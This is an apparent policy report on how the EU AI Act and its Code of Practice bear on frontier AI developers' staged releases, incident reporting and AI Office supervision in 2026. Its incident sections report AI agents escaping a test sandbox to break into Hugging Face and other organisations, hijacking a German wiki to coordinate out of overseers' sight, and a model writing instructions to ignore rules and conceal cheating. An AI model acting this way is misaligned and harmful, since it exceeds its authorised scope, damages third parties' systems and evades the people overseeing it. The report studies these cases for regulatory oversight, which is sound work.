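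The Code's language is much broader. Signatories recognise that they should manage risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's guidelines, which start that lifecycle at the beginning of the large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The law firm Freshfields traces the lifecycle duties to recitals 114 and 115 of the Act. Measure 4.2 also covers developing and using a model, and the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The Code also has a security appendix on protecting the parameters of unreleased models.

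The better reading of the Code is that signatories have promised to control the risks of unreleased models, even where the Act alone might not require it. A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over the Code's, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development. An unreleased model would then not be a "model" under the Code. But this would make the Code's rules on development and unreleased parameters almost meaningless, and signatories have agreed to interpret the text in light of its purpose.

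The table sets out what follows at each stage. It is an inference from the two texts, and the Commission has not endorsed it.

| Situation | Duties under the Act | What a signatory has promised | Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training and expected to pass the compute threshold | Notify the Commission; the rest is disputed | Light tests, security, and no further development if the risks are unacceptable | Not yet |
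| Used only by the company's staff | Disputed, but more likely to apply if staff in the EU use it | The same, and no use if the risks are unacceptable | Only if internal use counts as placing on the market |
| Offered to selected customers, all outside the EU | Disputed | The same | Not for these sales alone |
| Offered to selected customers in the EU | All duties apply | A full risk assessment before release | Due at release |

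A small European pilot could therefore bring in the full set of duties, while a much larger American one might not. A company that wants to avoid those duties has a reason to leave European customers out of its first group of testers. California's law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, so it has no equivalent gap. If an American developer adds safeguards for its own staff's use of a model, California's law is at least as likely to be the cause as the EU's.

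### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners, mostly American companies, were to use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities".

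Anthropic also wrote in the card that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, according to a commenter who quotes the card in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*. This is plausible because the company's Frontier Compliance Framework has tiers for cyber offence and the policy does not. The card also covers tests under the framework, so the framework could have required the restriction, but Anthropic has not said so in anything it has published.

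The danger alone might have been enough reason for Anthropic to keep the model from the public. The blogger Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos* that general access would have given attackers ways into almost all the world's software. By June, Reuters (2026) was reporting that such fears "now seem overstated", but Anthropic had to decide in April. If it believed anything close to Zvi's account then, it would not have needed a European rule to withhold the model.

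On 17 April, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's cyber models were not yet available in the EU and that it was discussing them with the company. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the duty to manage risk under the Code covers a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). His remark fits the broad reading of the Code, but he made it at a press briefing, and it does not settle what the Act requires for a model that no European customer can buy.

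Anthropic's next release, in June 2026, may have made that question less important. It was a single model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks requests in dangerous areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is only for trusted partners. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as the same model, and a Model Report must cover versions in use as well as those on sale. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 in the EU, it must therefore also tell the AI Office about the risks of Mythos 5, even if no European has access to it.

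### What European bodies were allowed to see

European officials wanted two kinds of access to Mythos, neither of which would have put the model on sale in Europe. The AI Office, which supervises Anthropic, might need to test the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was interested in it as a tool that could help protect European networks.

The Commission tried for weeks to get access and failed, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The magazine also quotes the complaint that selective distribution creates a bottleneck and could harm Europe's technological sovereignty. In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told members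 of the European Parliament on 6 May that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction when those powers took effect.

Regnier's promise was more confident than the law justifies. If the Commission had formally demanded access, Anthropic could have argued that Mythos Preview was outside the Act as long as nobody in the EU used it. The Commission would then have had to rely on the broad reading of internal deployment or on Anthropic's commitments under the Code.

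OpenAI, by contrast, planned in May to offer the AI Office access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber for a review, according to MLex's *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model*. The Parliament Magazine describes the cyber model as part of an "EU Cyber Action Plan", which also offered access to businesses and governments and included security briefings. The Commission did not yet have the power to compel any of this. OpenAI may have wanted goodwill from its future supervisor, European customers for its cyber model, or a favourable comparison with Anthropic.

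Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Anthropic's Mythos model and request access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, but the two sides still had to agree on secure arrangements, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. On 1 June, the Commission welcomed "potential future access" without confirming that ENISA had received any.

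Anthropic's offer is the best documented sign of European influence in the episode. It followed weeks of public pressure and came two months before the enforcement powers began. But Anthropic made it to a cybersecurity agency that does not enforce the AI Act, and it did not change who could buy the model. Political pressure explains the offer at least as well as Article 55 does.

### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

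OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra before and after release. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level for cyber risk. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers had begun five days earlier, and Measure 4.2 covers this kind of internal decision. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems in July, which is a much more obvious reason to tighten controls than the start of enforcement.

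OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it promised paying ChatGPT users and API customers access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. This closely matches the Code's example of staged access, but OpenAI justified its precautions by citing the Critical threshold in its own Preparedness Framework. There is no documented EU role in the timing or the choice of the first customers.

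OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It shelved a release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Seven weeks after that report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

This case resembles an application of Measure 4.2 more closely than any other in 2026. The fault falls under loss of control, one of the Code's four named risks, and the company held the model back after finding it. But the company also had strong legal and commercial reasons to hold it back, because its agents had already broken into other people's systems. The press reports do not mention the Code or the AI Office.

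OpenAI may have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra internally after shelving its public release. Its promise under Measure 4.2 covers internal use too, but outsiders could see only that the launch did not happen, not whether internal use stopped.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta is a useful comparison because it has not signed the Code, so only the Act binds it. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). Because a company outside the Code reports the same kind of caution as the signatories, the Code is a weaker explanation for the signatories' caution. However, Zuckerberg's remark is not independent evidence of what caused the delay, and Meta could still have been thinking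 of its duties under Article 55.

In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer with downloadable parameters, according to *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (Hindustan Times, August 2026). Meta can't vet each user of such a model or withdraw it once it has been downloaded. If Muse Glimmer counts as a systemic-risk model, the Act required Meta to address its risks before the first download in the EU. Neither the other model's delay nor Muse Glimmer's open release has a documented connection with EU law.

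### Launches that came late to Europe, or never came

The table lists the documented cases since August 2025 in which a company withheld, delayed or limited an AI product that Europeans might otherwise have had. It leaves out short delays that companies did not explain.

| Product | Who had to wait or go without | Stated or reported reason | Attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live translation through Apple's AirPods, September 2025 | Users in the EU, until December | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act | EU competition law |
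| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The public everywhere; not available in the EU as of 17 April | A large increase in capabilities | The company's own decision |
| Claude Mythos and Fable models, June 2026 | Foreign nationals, temporarily | US government restrictions | US government |
| GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, September 2026 | Everyone except a small group of testers | Critical level of cyber risk | The company's own policy |
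| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | The public everywhere | Failures in internal safety tests | The company's own decision |
| A Meta Muse model, 2026 | The public, until its delayed launch | Safety and security concerns | The company's own decision |

In these cases, no company, official or news report attributes a delay to the systemic-risk duties. Apple's delay of a headphone feature is the only one attributed to EU law, specifically the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms.

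Unlike these cases, an earlier one was attributed to data-protection law. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint concerned the use of Europeans' data for training. The systemic-risk duties began a year later, so this case should not be counted as one of their effects.

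In June 2026, the US government cut Europeans off from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable frontier models by requiring the company to block foreign nationals. It lifted the restriction after Anthropic had worked to address its concerns. At a hearing on 14 July, members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic about Europe's dependence on such models, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

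The systemic-risk duties may have delayed some EU releases even though no such delay has been documented. A company can release a model later in Europe without explaining why, and a signatory that talks to the AI Office every month may not want to complain in public. But a company that dislikes a European law benefits from blaming it for a missing product, as Apple did. If the duties had kept a flagship model out of the EU for long, somebody would probably have used that as an argument against them.

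### Does staged release show that the Code is working?

Some lawyers already attribute the restrictions on Mythos to the EU rules. In *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Kuśmierz (2026) notes that Anthropic signed the Code and that guidance on systemic risk suggests staged access, vetted users and monitoring. He writes that this "is exactly what Anthropic appears to be doing", and expects other developers to delay general access to their best models in the same way.

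As Kuśmierz says, the release is consistent with the Code, but a company can follow a rule without acting because of it. Developers were staging releases long before the Code existed. Zvi points to GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld as a precaution in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Code may simply describe what careful companies were already doing.

Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview in the United States, where the Code has no force, which is another reason to doubt that European compliance was the main motive. It could have stayed off the EU market and sold the model freely in the United States. EU law could explain the US restriction only if Anthropic applies its European Framework to releases everywhere. It may do so, since a single release process is cheaper than several, but it has not said that it does.

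Kuśmierz writes that, until recently, companies usually restricted their best models for commercial reasons, offering them as premium products to paying or strategic customers. Anthropic gives a security reason this time, but it could also have a commercial motive, since a trial with a few large companies is a good way to find customers.

The Code is more likely to affect what happens after a restricted release. Suppose a signatory offers a dangerous model only to vetted European customers and tells the AI Office that the risks are acceptable because nobody else can use it. If the company later wants to open the model to everyone, that justification no longer holds, so the Code would require it to reassess the risks and update its Model Report. It could go ahead only if it still found the risks acceptable without the vetting.

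## Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is meant for cases where a developer tests a model thoroughly and judges its risks acceptable, but turns out to be wrong. Few governments had a similar requirement when the duty began to apply. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

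The reporting duty was publicly tested in the summer of 2026, after agents (models that work through a task on their own, using tools) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computers. Both companies told the Commission, but it is less clear that they had to. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that follows, and in these cases the harm was small or hard to identify.

### What counts as a serious incident

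Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition applies throughout the Act, including to the rules on AI in hiring and medical care. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the term was abstract before the Commission issued guidance on it for high-risk systems. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets the third outcome narrowly. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, companies need to report only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale,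 such as discrimination by recruitment software.

The word "indirectly" widens the definition again. Suppose a hospital uses software built on a general-purpose model, the software recommends a wrong dose, and a patient dies after a doctor follows the advice. The model's error led to the death through the doctor's decision, so the provider of the model would have a serious incident to report once it learned of the model's involvement.

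The Act's list of harms does not include hacking. An attack on a hospital's network could count as a serious incident if it harmed patients, but an intrusion that only exposed a software company's files might not. Commitment 9 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) fills much of this gap by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches as well as the harms in the Act.

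| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within | Named in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the removal of a model's parameters from secure storage | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

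Infrastructure has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because the authorities may still be able to stop a blackout from spreading.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. It is enough for the company to suspect with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. The Code allows a later report only in exceptional circumstances.

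Signatories must also look for incidents, because otherwise they would never become aware of any. Their sources must include police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting an incident. According to the Code's recitals, in the copy from the Future of Life Institute, this work has to start early because the relevant records are often scattered and may be overwritten before the company notices that anything went wrong.

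### From the first notice to the final report

The Commission published a template for serious incident reports on 4 November 2025. Its fields follow the list of information in Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

In the initial report, the company gives the dates of the incident, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the available evidence of its involvement. It also describes its response, recommends what the authorities should do and notes anything it doesn't yet know. The duty is to report what is known, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

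The company has longer to explain why the incident happened. Its root cause analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company must also report related patterns from its monitoring, including near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, adding this information as it becomes available. The final report must cover all the required information and is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

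An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done this. It could delay the final report by treating an incident as unresolved, but it would then have to keep sending intermediate reports.

Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this principle with data-breach notifications under EU privacy law, which do not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether anyone can yet say how it will work in practice. Even so, nothing in Commitment 9 prevents the AI Office from using a reported fact, such as that a company switched off a safeguard, to decide whether the company broke the law.

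The template also has no clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which act legal would have expected because companies report in stages. The AI Office could therefore have trouble telling an incomplete initial report from a poor final one.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The table gives the publicly known dates for the three cases. The hardest dates to establish are when the companies first knew about each case and when they told the Commission.

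| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's cyber tests | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | About two months in spring 2026 |
| Company knew | 20 July | By 30 July at the latest | Weeks before September, according to press reports |
| Commission knew | Before OpenAI went public, according to officials | Before Anthropic went public, according to officials | By 7 September |
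| Public knew | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 30 July, from Anthropic | Early September, from Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a breach at Hugging Face, which runs a public platform where developers share AI models and data sets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had cut the test environment off from the internet and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. The agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently without being told to.

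METR later counted about 1,200 agents in the test, of which about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). If the five-day deadline applied, OpenAI had until 25 July to send an initial report. If it had sent that report on the last day, the first intermediate report would have been due by 22 August. If OpenAI had treated the incident as resolved on 26 August, when it published the technical report, its final report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 October.

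OpenAI seems to have first notified the Commission well within the five days. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission directly before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI would have done so about a day after it identified its agents. But its briefing may not have included all the information required in an initial report, and the official still expected both companies to provide more.

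The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, according to *AI Goes Off Script*, an article by Fischer and Presta (2026) for the think tank CEPA. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. Their earlier reports had evidently not answered these questions adequately.

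OpenAI gave the public a fuller account in August, when it published its technical report, produced with outside help from the security company CrowdStrike, alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed what outsiders still needed to know, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. The Code's root cause analysis would have to cover much of this, but it goes to the regulator, and OpenAI's publication was voluntary.

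### Anthropic's three organisations

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents going back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

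Anthropic attributed the incidents to weaknesses in a third party's testing environment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). That may be a fair explanation, but it does not remove the duty to report, because the Code covers breaches that the model's involvement led to "directly or indirectly", whoever set up the test. Contractors' mistakes belong in the report's root cause analysis.

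Whether Anthropic met the deadline depends on when it learned of each breach. If it found all three in late July by reviewing old test records, it could have told the Commission in time. If its staff had recognised one in April, the initial report would have been due that spring. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report, but the combined report must meet the deadline for the first of them.

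OpenAI and Anthropic made these disclosures shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Neither company had an obvious duty to tell a regulator elsewhere, since the American state laws arguably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Their early notices to the Commission are therefore a fairly good sign that the EU rules had some effect. The companies may also have wanted good relations with a regulator that would soon be able to fine them.

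### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. They wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Outside researchers found the posts. Reuters then reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the episode and chosen not to disclose it (NDTV, *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*). OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported (The Business Times, *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*).

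On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the episode weeks before the company said anything in public. If the five-day deadline applied, a report sent in September would have been late, while one sent soon after the discovery could have been on time. If the episode was not a serious incident, OpenAI was not required to report it and no deadline applied.

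Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier did not explain which duty the report fell under either. He said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they plan to take (The Next Web). That standard is easier to apply to the Hugging Face attack than to the wiki episode, because a company can strengthen its test environment and show that the new barriers work. For the wiki episode, OpenAI would have to explain how it will detect agents that use an ordinary public website for an unintended purpose.

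### Did the companies have to report?

Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, which arguably led to none of the outcomes in the Act's definition. They add that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that its guidance is not binding. In support, they link to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an article on the legal site Lawfare. In that article, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

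Judging by the text, Bastians and Herbosch are right about OpenAI, mainly because OpenAI signed the Code. Measure 9.3 requires a report when a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, and it gives cyberattacks as an example. It does not require the breach to injure anyone or damage property as well. Its other example, the removal of a model's parameters from secure storage, might cause no immediate harm, so the drafters must have meant that a serious breach is enough.

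OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. Measure 9.3 would then only set deadlines for events that already meet the Act's definition, and OpenAI would have to report a breach only if it caused something like serious harm to property. This reading is possible, and the line about breaches would still serve a purpose by shortening the deadline for such a case from 15 days to five.

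Signatories to the Code, including OpenAI, have agreed to interpret it in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. This makes it hard for them to dismiss the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches as non-binding, though companies that haven't signed can ignore it more easily.

Under the Act alone, the case for a duty to report is much weaker. Someone would have to show that the damage to Hugging Face's systems was serious harm to property, but Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. A large leak of personal data might infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, but according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data. If Meta's agents had carried out the same attack, Meta could have argued that it did not have to report it because it has not signed the Code. What Bastians and Herbosch warn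 about could happen in this way.

A second dispute is whether the duties cover the model chiefly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI says was an internal research model that it never released. The Next Web writes that the duties in Article 55 begin only when a company places a model on the market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission disagrees, at least where a loss of control during testing affects the EU's internal market. Commitment 9 covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory has a weak case for excluding an unreleased model, whatever the Act alone requires.

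It also fits the facts poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack alongside the unreleased model. If EU customers could already use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could not attribute the whole attack to an unreleased model, even though OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test. Anthropic gave trusted partners access to Mythos 5 in June, although some of the breaches in its case may have happened before then.

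The lack of measurable harm is a much better argument, and it probably holds for the German wiki. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and nothing was stolen. If anyone could edit the wiki, writing on it may not have been a cybersecurity breach, let alone a serious one. The answer might change if the agents had to get past a login or destroyed the site's old contents. Based on the public facts, OpenAI seems to have told the Commission about something that neither the Act nor the Code clearly required it to report.

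### Misbehaviour that harms nobody

This result is odd because loss of control is one of the four risks the Code names. OpenAI's agents had occupied a stranger's website for two months for their own communication. A regulator concerned about loss of control would want to know about that, whether or not the owner lost anything.

The Code requires companies to report one kind of model misbehaviour before it hurts anyone. If a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage, the company has five days to tell the AI Office. If a model sets up a message board where its copies can coordinate out of the company's sight, the company has no reporting deadline unless a serious breach or one of the listed harms follows. The copying is more dangerous because a model that has left the company's computers is hard to switch off, but hidden coordination could make such copying easier.

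A company could treat the wiki as a near miss, which the Code does not require it to report separately. It may have to mention a near miss when it reports a connected serious incident. For example, if the agents' messages on the wiki helped to explain their behaviour at Hugging Face, the episode would belong in OpenAI's root cause analysis of that attack. Otherwise, the AI Office might learn of the wiki episode months later or not at all.

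Arnold and Llerena propose that incident laws in general should instead base the duty to report on how much the information is likely to change what the government or public understands about the risks. They would include loss of control and model theft even when nobody is harmed. They also point out that laws often make reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can establish, such as whether a model was being deceptive. A short early notice would avoid this problem, and the company could supply the details later.

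Models often behave unexpectedly. If every strange output required a report within days, the AI Office would receive thousands, and the companies with the best monitoring would have the most to report. Arnold and Llerena recognise that badly designed duties can discourage companies from looking for problems. They suggest light requirements, longer deadlines for most events, and anonymised reports that combine many cases.

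One workable limit would be to require a brief notice whenever a model acts without permission on a computer outside the company's control. This would cover the wiki and Hugging Face cases, but not a model that only cheats on an internal test. It would miss some worrying behaviour inside the company, such as a model learning to hide its intentions from monitors, but it would be easier to apply than a rule that depends on the model's intent.

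Even a better definition would not help if the company failed to notice the event. The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI's monitoring, caught the German wiki event. The Code requires companies to read research papers and news reports, so the reporting period would at least start once such findings came out, if the event was serious enough to count.

### What OpenAI and other developers now promise to disclose

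OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode on 5 September and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 16 September, OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour.

OpenAI's framework for reporting unexpected model behaviour is voluntary. It defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, whether or not anyone was harmed. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within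 six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Large investigations have no fixed timetable.

Varghese writes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that OpenAI told reporters the Hugging Face attack would have counted as a large investigation. The public could therefore learn about a minor case within days and wait much longer for a serious one. Some delay is justified, since victims may need to secure their systems first. The Code instead handles this problem by requiring an early report that can have gaps.

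The Code's deadlines do not cover the kind of misbehaviour seen in the six cases. In one, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. In another, agents that were supposed to work only with local copies put files online to share them with one another. An unreleased model wrote instructions during training that told an agent to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. As the press describes them, none of these cases led to any of the harms in Measure 9.3.

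OpenAI admits that its earlier disclosures were "ad hoc" and that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. It now promises to publish cases before it has fully explained or fixed them. The first six reports don't yet show that it can do this quickly, since the earliest case dates from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI also says the reports are not a complete account and don't show how often its models misbehave.

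OpenAI promised the framework within days of the Reuters report on the wiki, so it looks more like a response to the press than to EU law. EU law may have played a smaller part. In May, OpenAI had already listed investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the sources for its risk assessments, combining the EU's legal term with California's. But neither law required the company to publish reports on harmless misbehaviour.

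No industry-wide standard exists for disclosing misalignment. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. The newspaper adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents months after they happened. Anthropic published a detailed report on its own cases. In September, six companies including Google, Meta and xAI signed a White House accord, but Fischer and Presta describe its contents as controls and audits, which are different from a deadline for reporting incidents.

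Commitment 9 is still the signatories' most specific promise on reporting incidents, and it does not limit reports to incidents inside the EU. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by writing to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. If the breach was serious, the company also had to report it to the AI Office within five days of learning that its agent was involved.

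Commitment 9 does not require a signatory to tell the victim or the public. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months and spoke publicly only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. As a signatory, Google may have had to report to the AI Office within days, but it could have done so without telling the public.

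## How the AI Office supervises developers

Signatories send most of what they write under the Code only to the AI Office, so the Office is often the only outsider that can object to a careless risk estimate or an incomplete incident report. Since 2 August 2026, it has had legal powers to back up its objections. By early December, the only power it was publicly known to have used was the mildest, the request for information.

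### From a conversation to a fine

The Office can put pressure on a developer by talking to it, without using its legal powers. Those powers are set out in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three articles as steps of increasing severity.

| Step | What triggers it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
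| Compliance dialogue | No legal trigger | Ask questions, which the developer may decline to answer |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants to check compliance with Article 53 or 55 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the scientific panel issues an alert | Test the model, or have independent experts test it, with access up to the source code |
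| Measures (Article 93) | The developer is breaking the rules, or the model poses a serious systemic risk | Require compliance or safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, including a failure to answer or to give access | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission can fine a developer without going through every step first. For example, it can fine one that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer, even if the developer's model is safe.

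The maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers is 3% of turnover, as stated in a legal guide on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for these answers as for the other breaches it lists. Christoph gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but those figures come from Article 99, which covers false information about AI systems given to national authorities.

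For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of a larger turnover is more than €15 million. The actual fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands access to a model or orders measures. If the developer then offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a developer whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to have outsiders check its test environments. EU competition law has a similar procedure, which lets a company settle a case without a formal finding that it broke the law.

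Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a fine. That seems right for a developer that earns money every day from its newest model.

### A year of talking

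From August 2025, the AI Office could only hold talks with providers. EUbusiness reported that it planned to work closely with them that year, especially those that followed the Code. The European Commission calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says they continue now that it has stronger powers.

Companies' representatives have said little in public about these talks. An exception is Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm, Prighter, represents model providers in the EU. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he says the supervision was "very cooperative" in that first year. He saw it at first hand, but he also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the Office.

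The AI Office was less satisfied. In March 2026 one of its officials said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones hesitated to share information, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026). The larger providers also hesitated to share the mandatory summary of training data. The two accounts are compatible, because a regulator that cannot compel companies has to be cooperative, and large companies that know this can take their time.

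### Did GPT-5 comply at launch?

The limits of that year soon became clear. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* that by mid-September there were public concerns that the model did not meet the Act's requirements.

OpenAI's deadline for GPT-5 depends on whether it was legally a new model, since only older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer makes from the same large pre-training run as versions of one model, whatever they are called. OpenAI could therefore claim the two extra years only if it built GPT-5 on the pre-training run of a model it was already selling in the EU. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to settle this.

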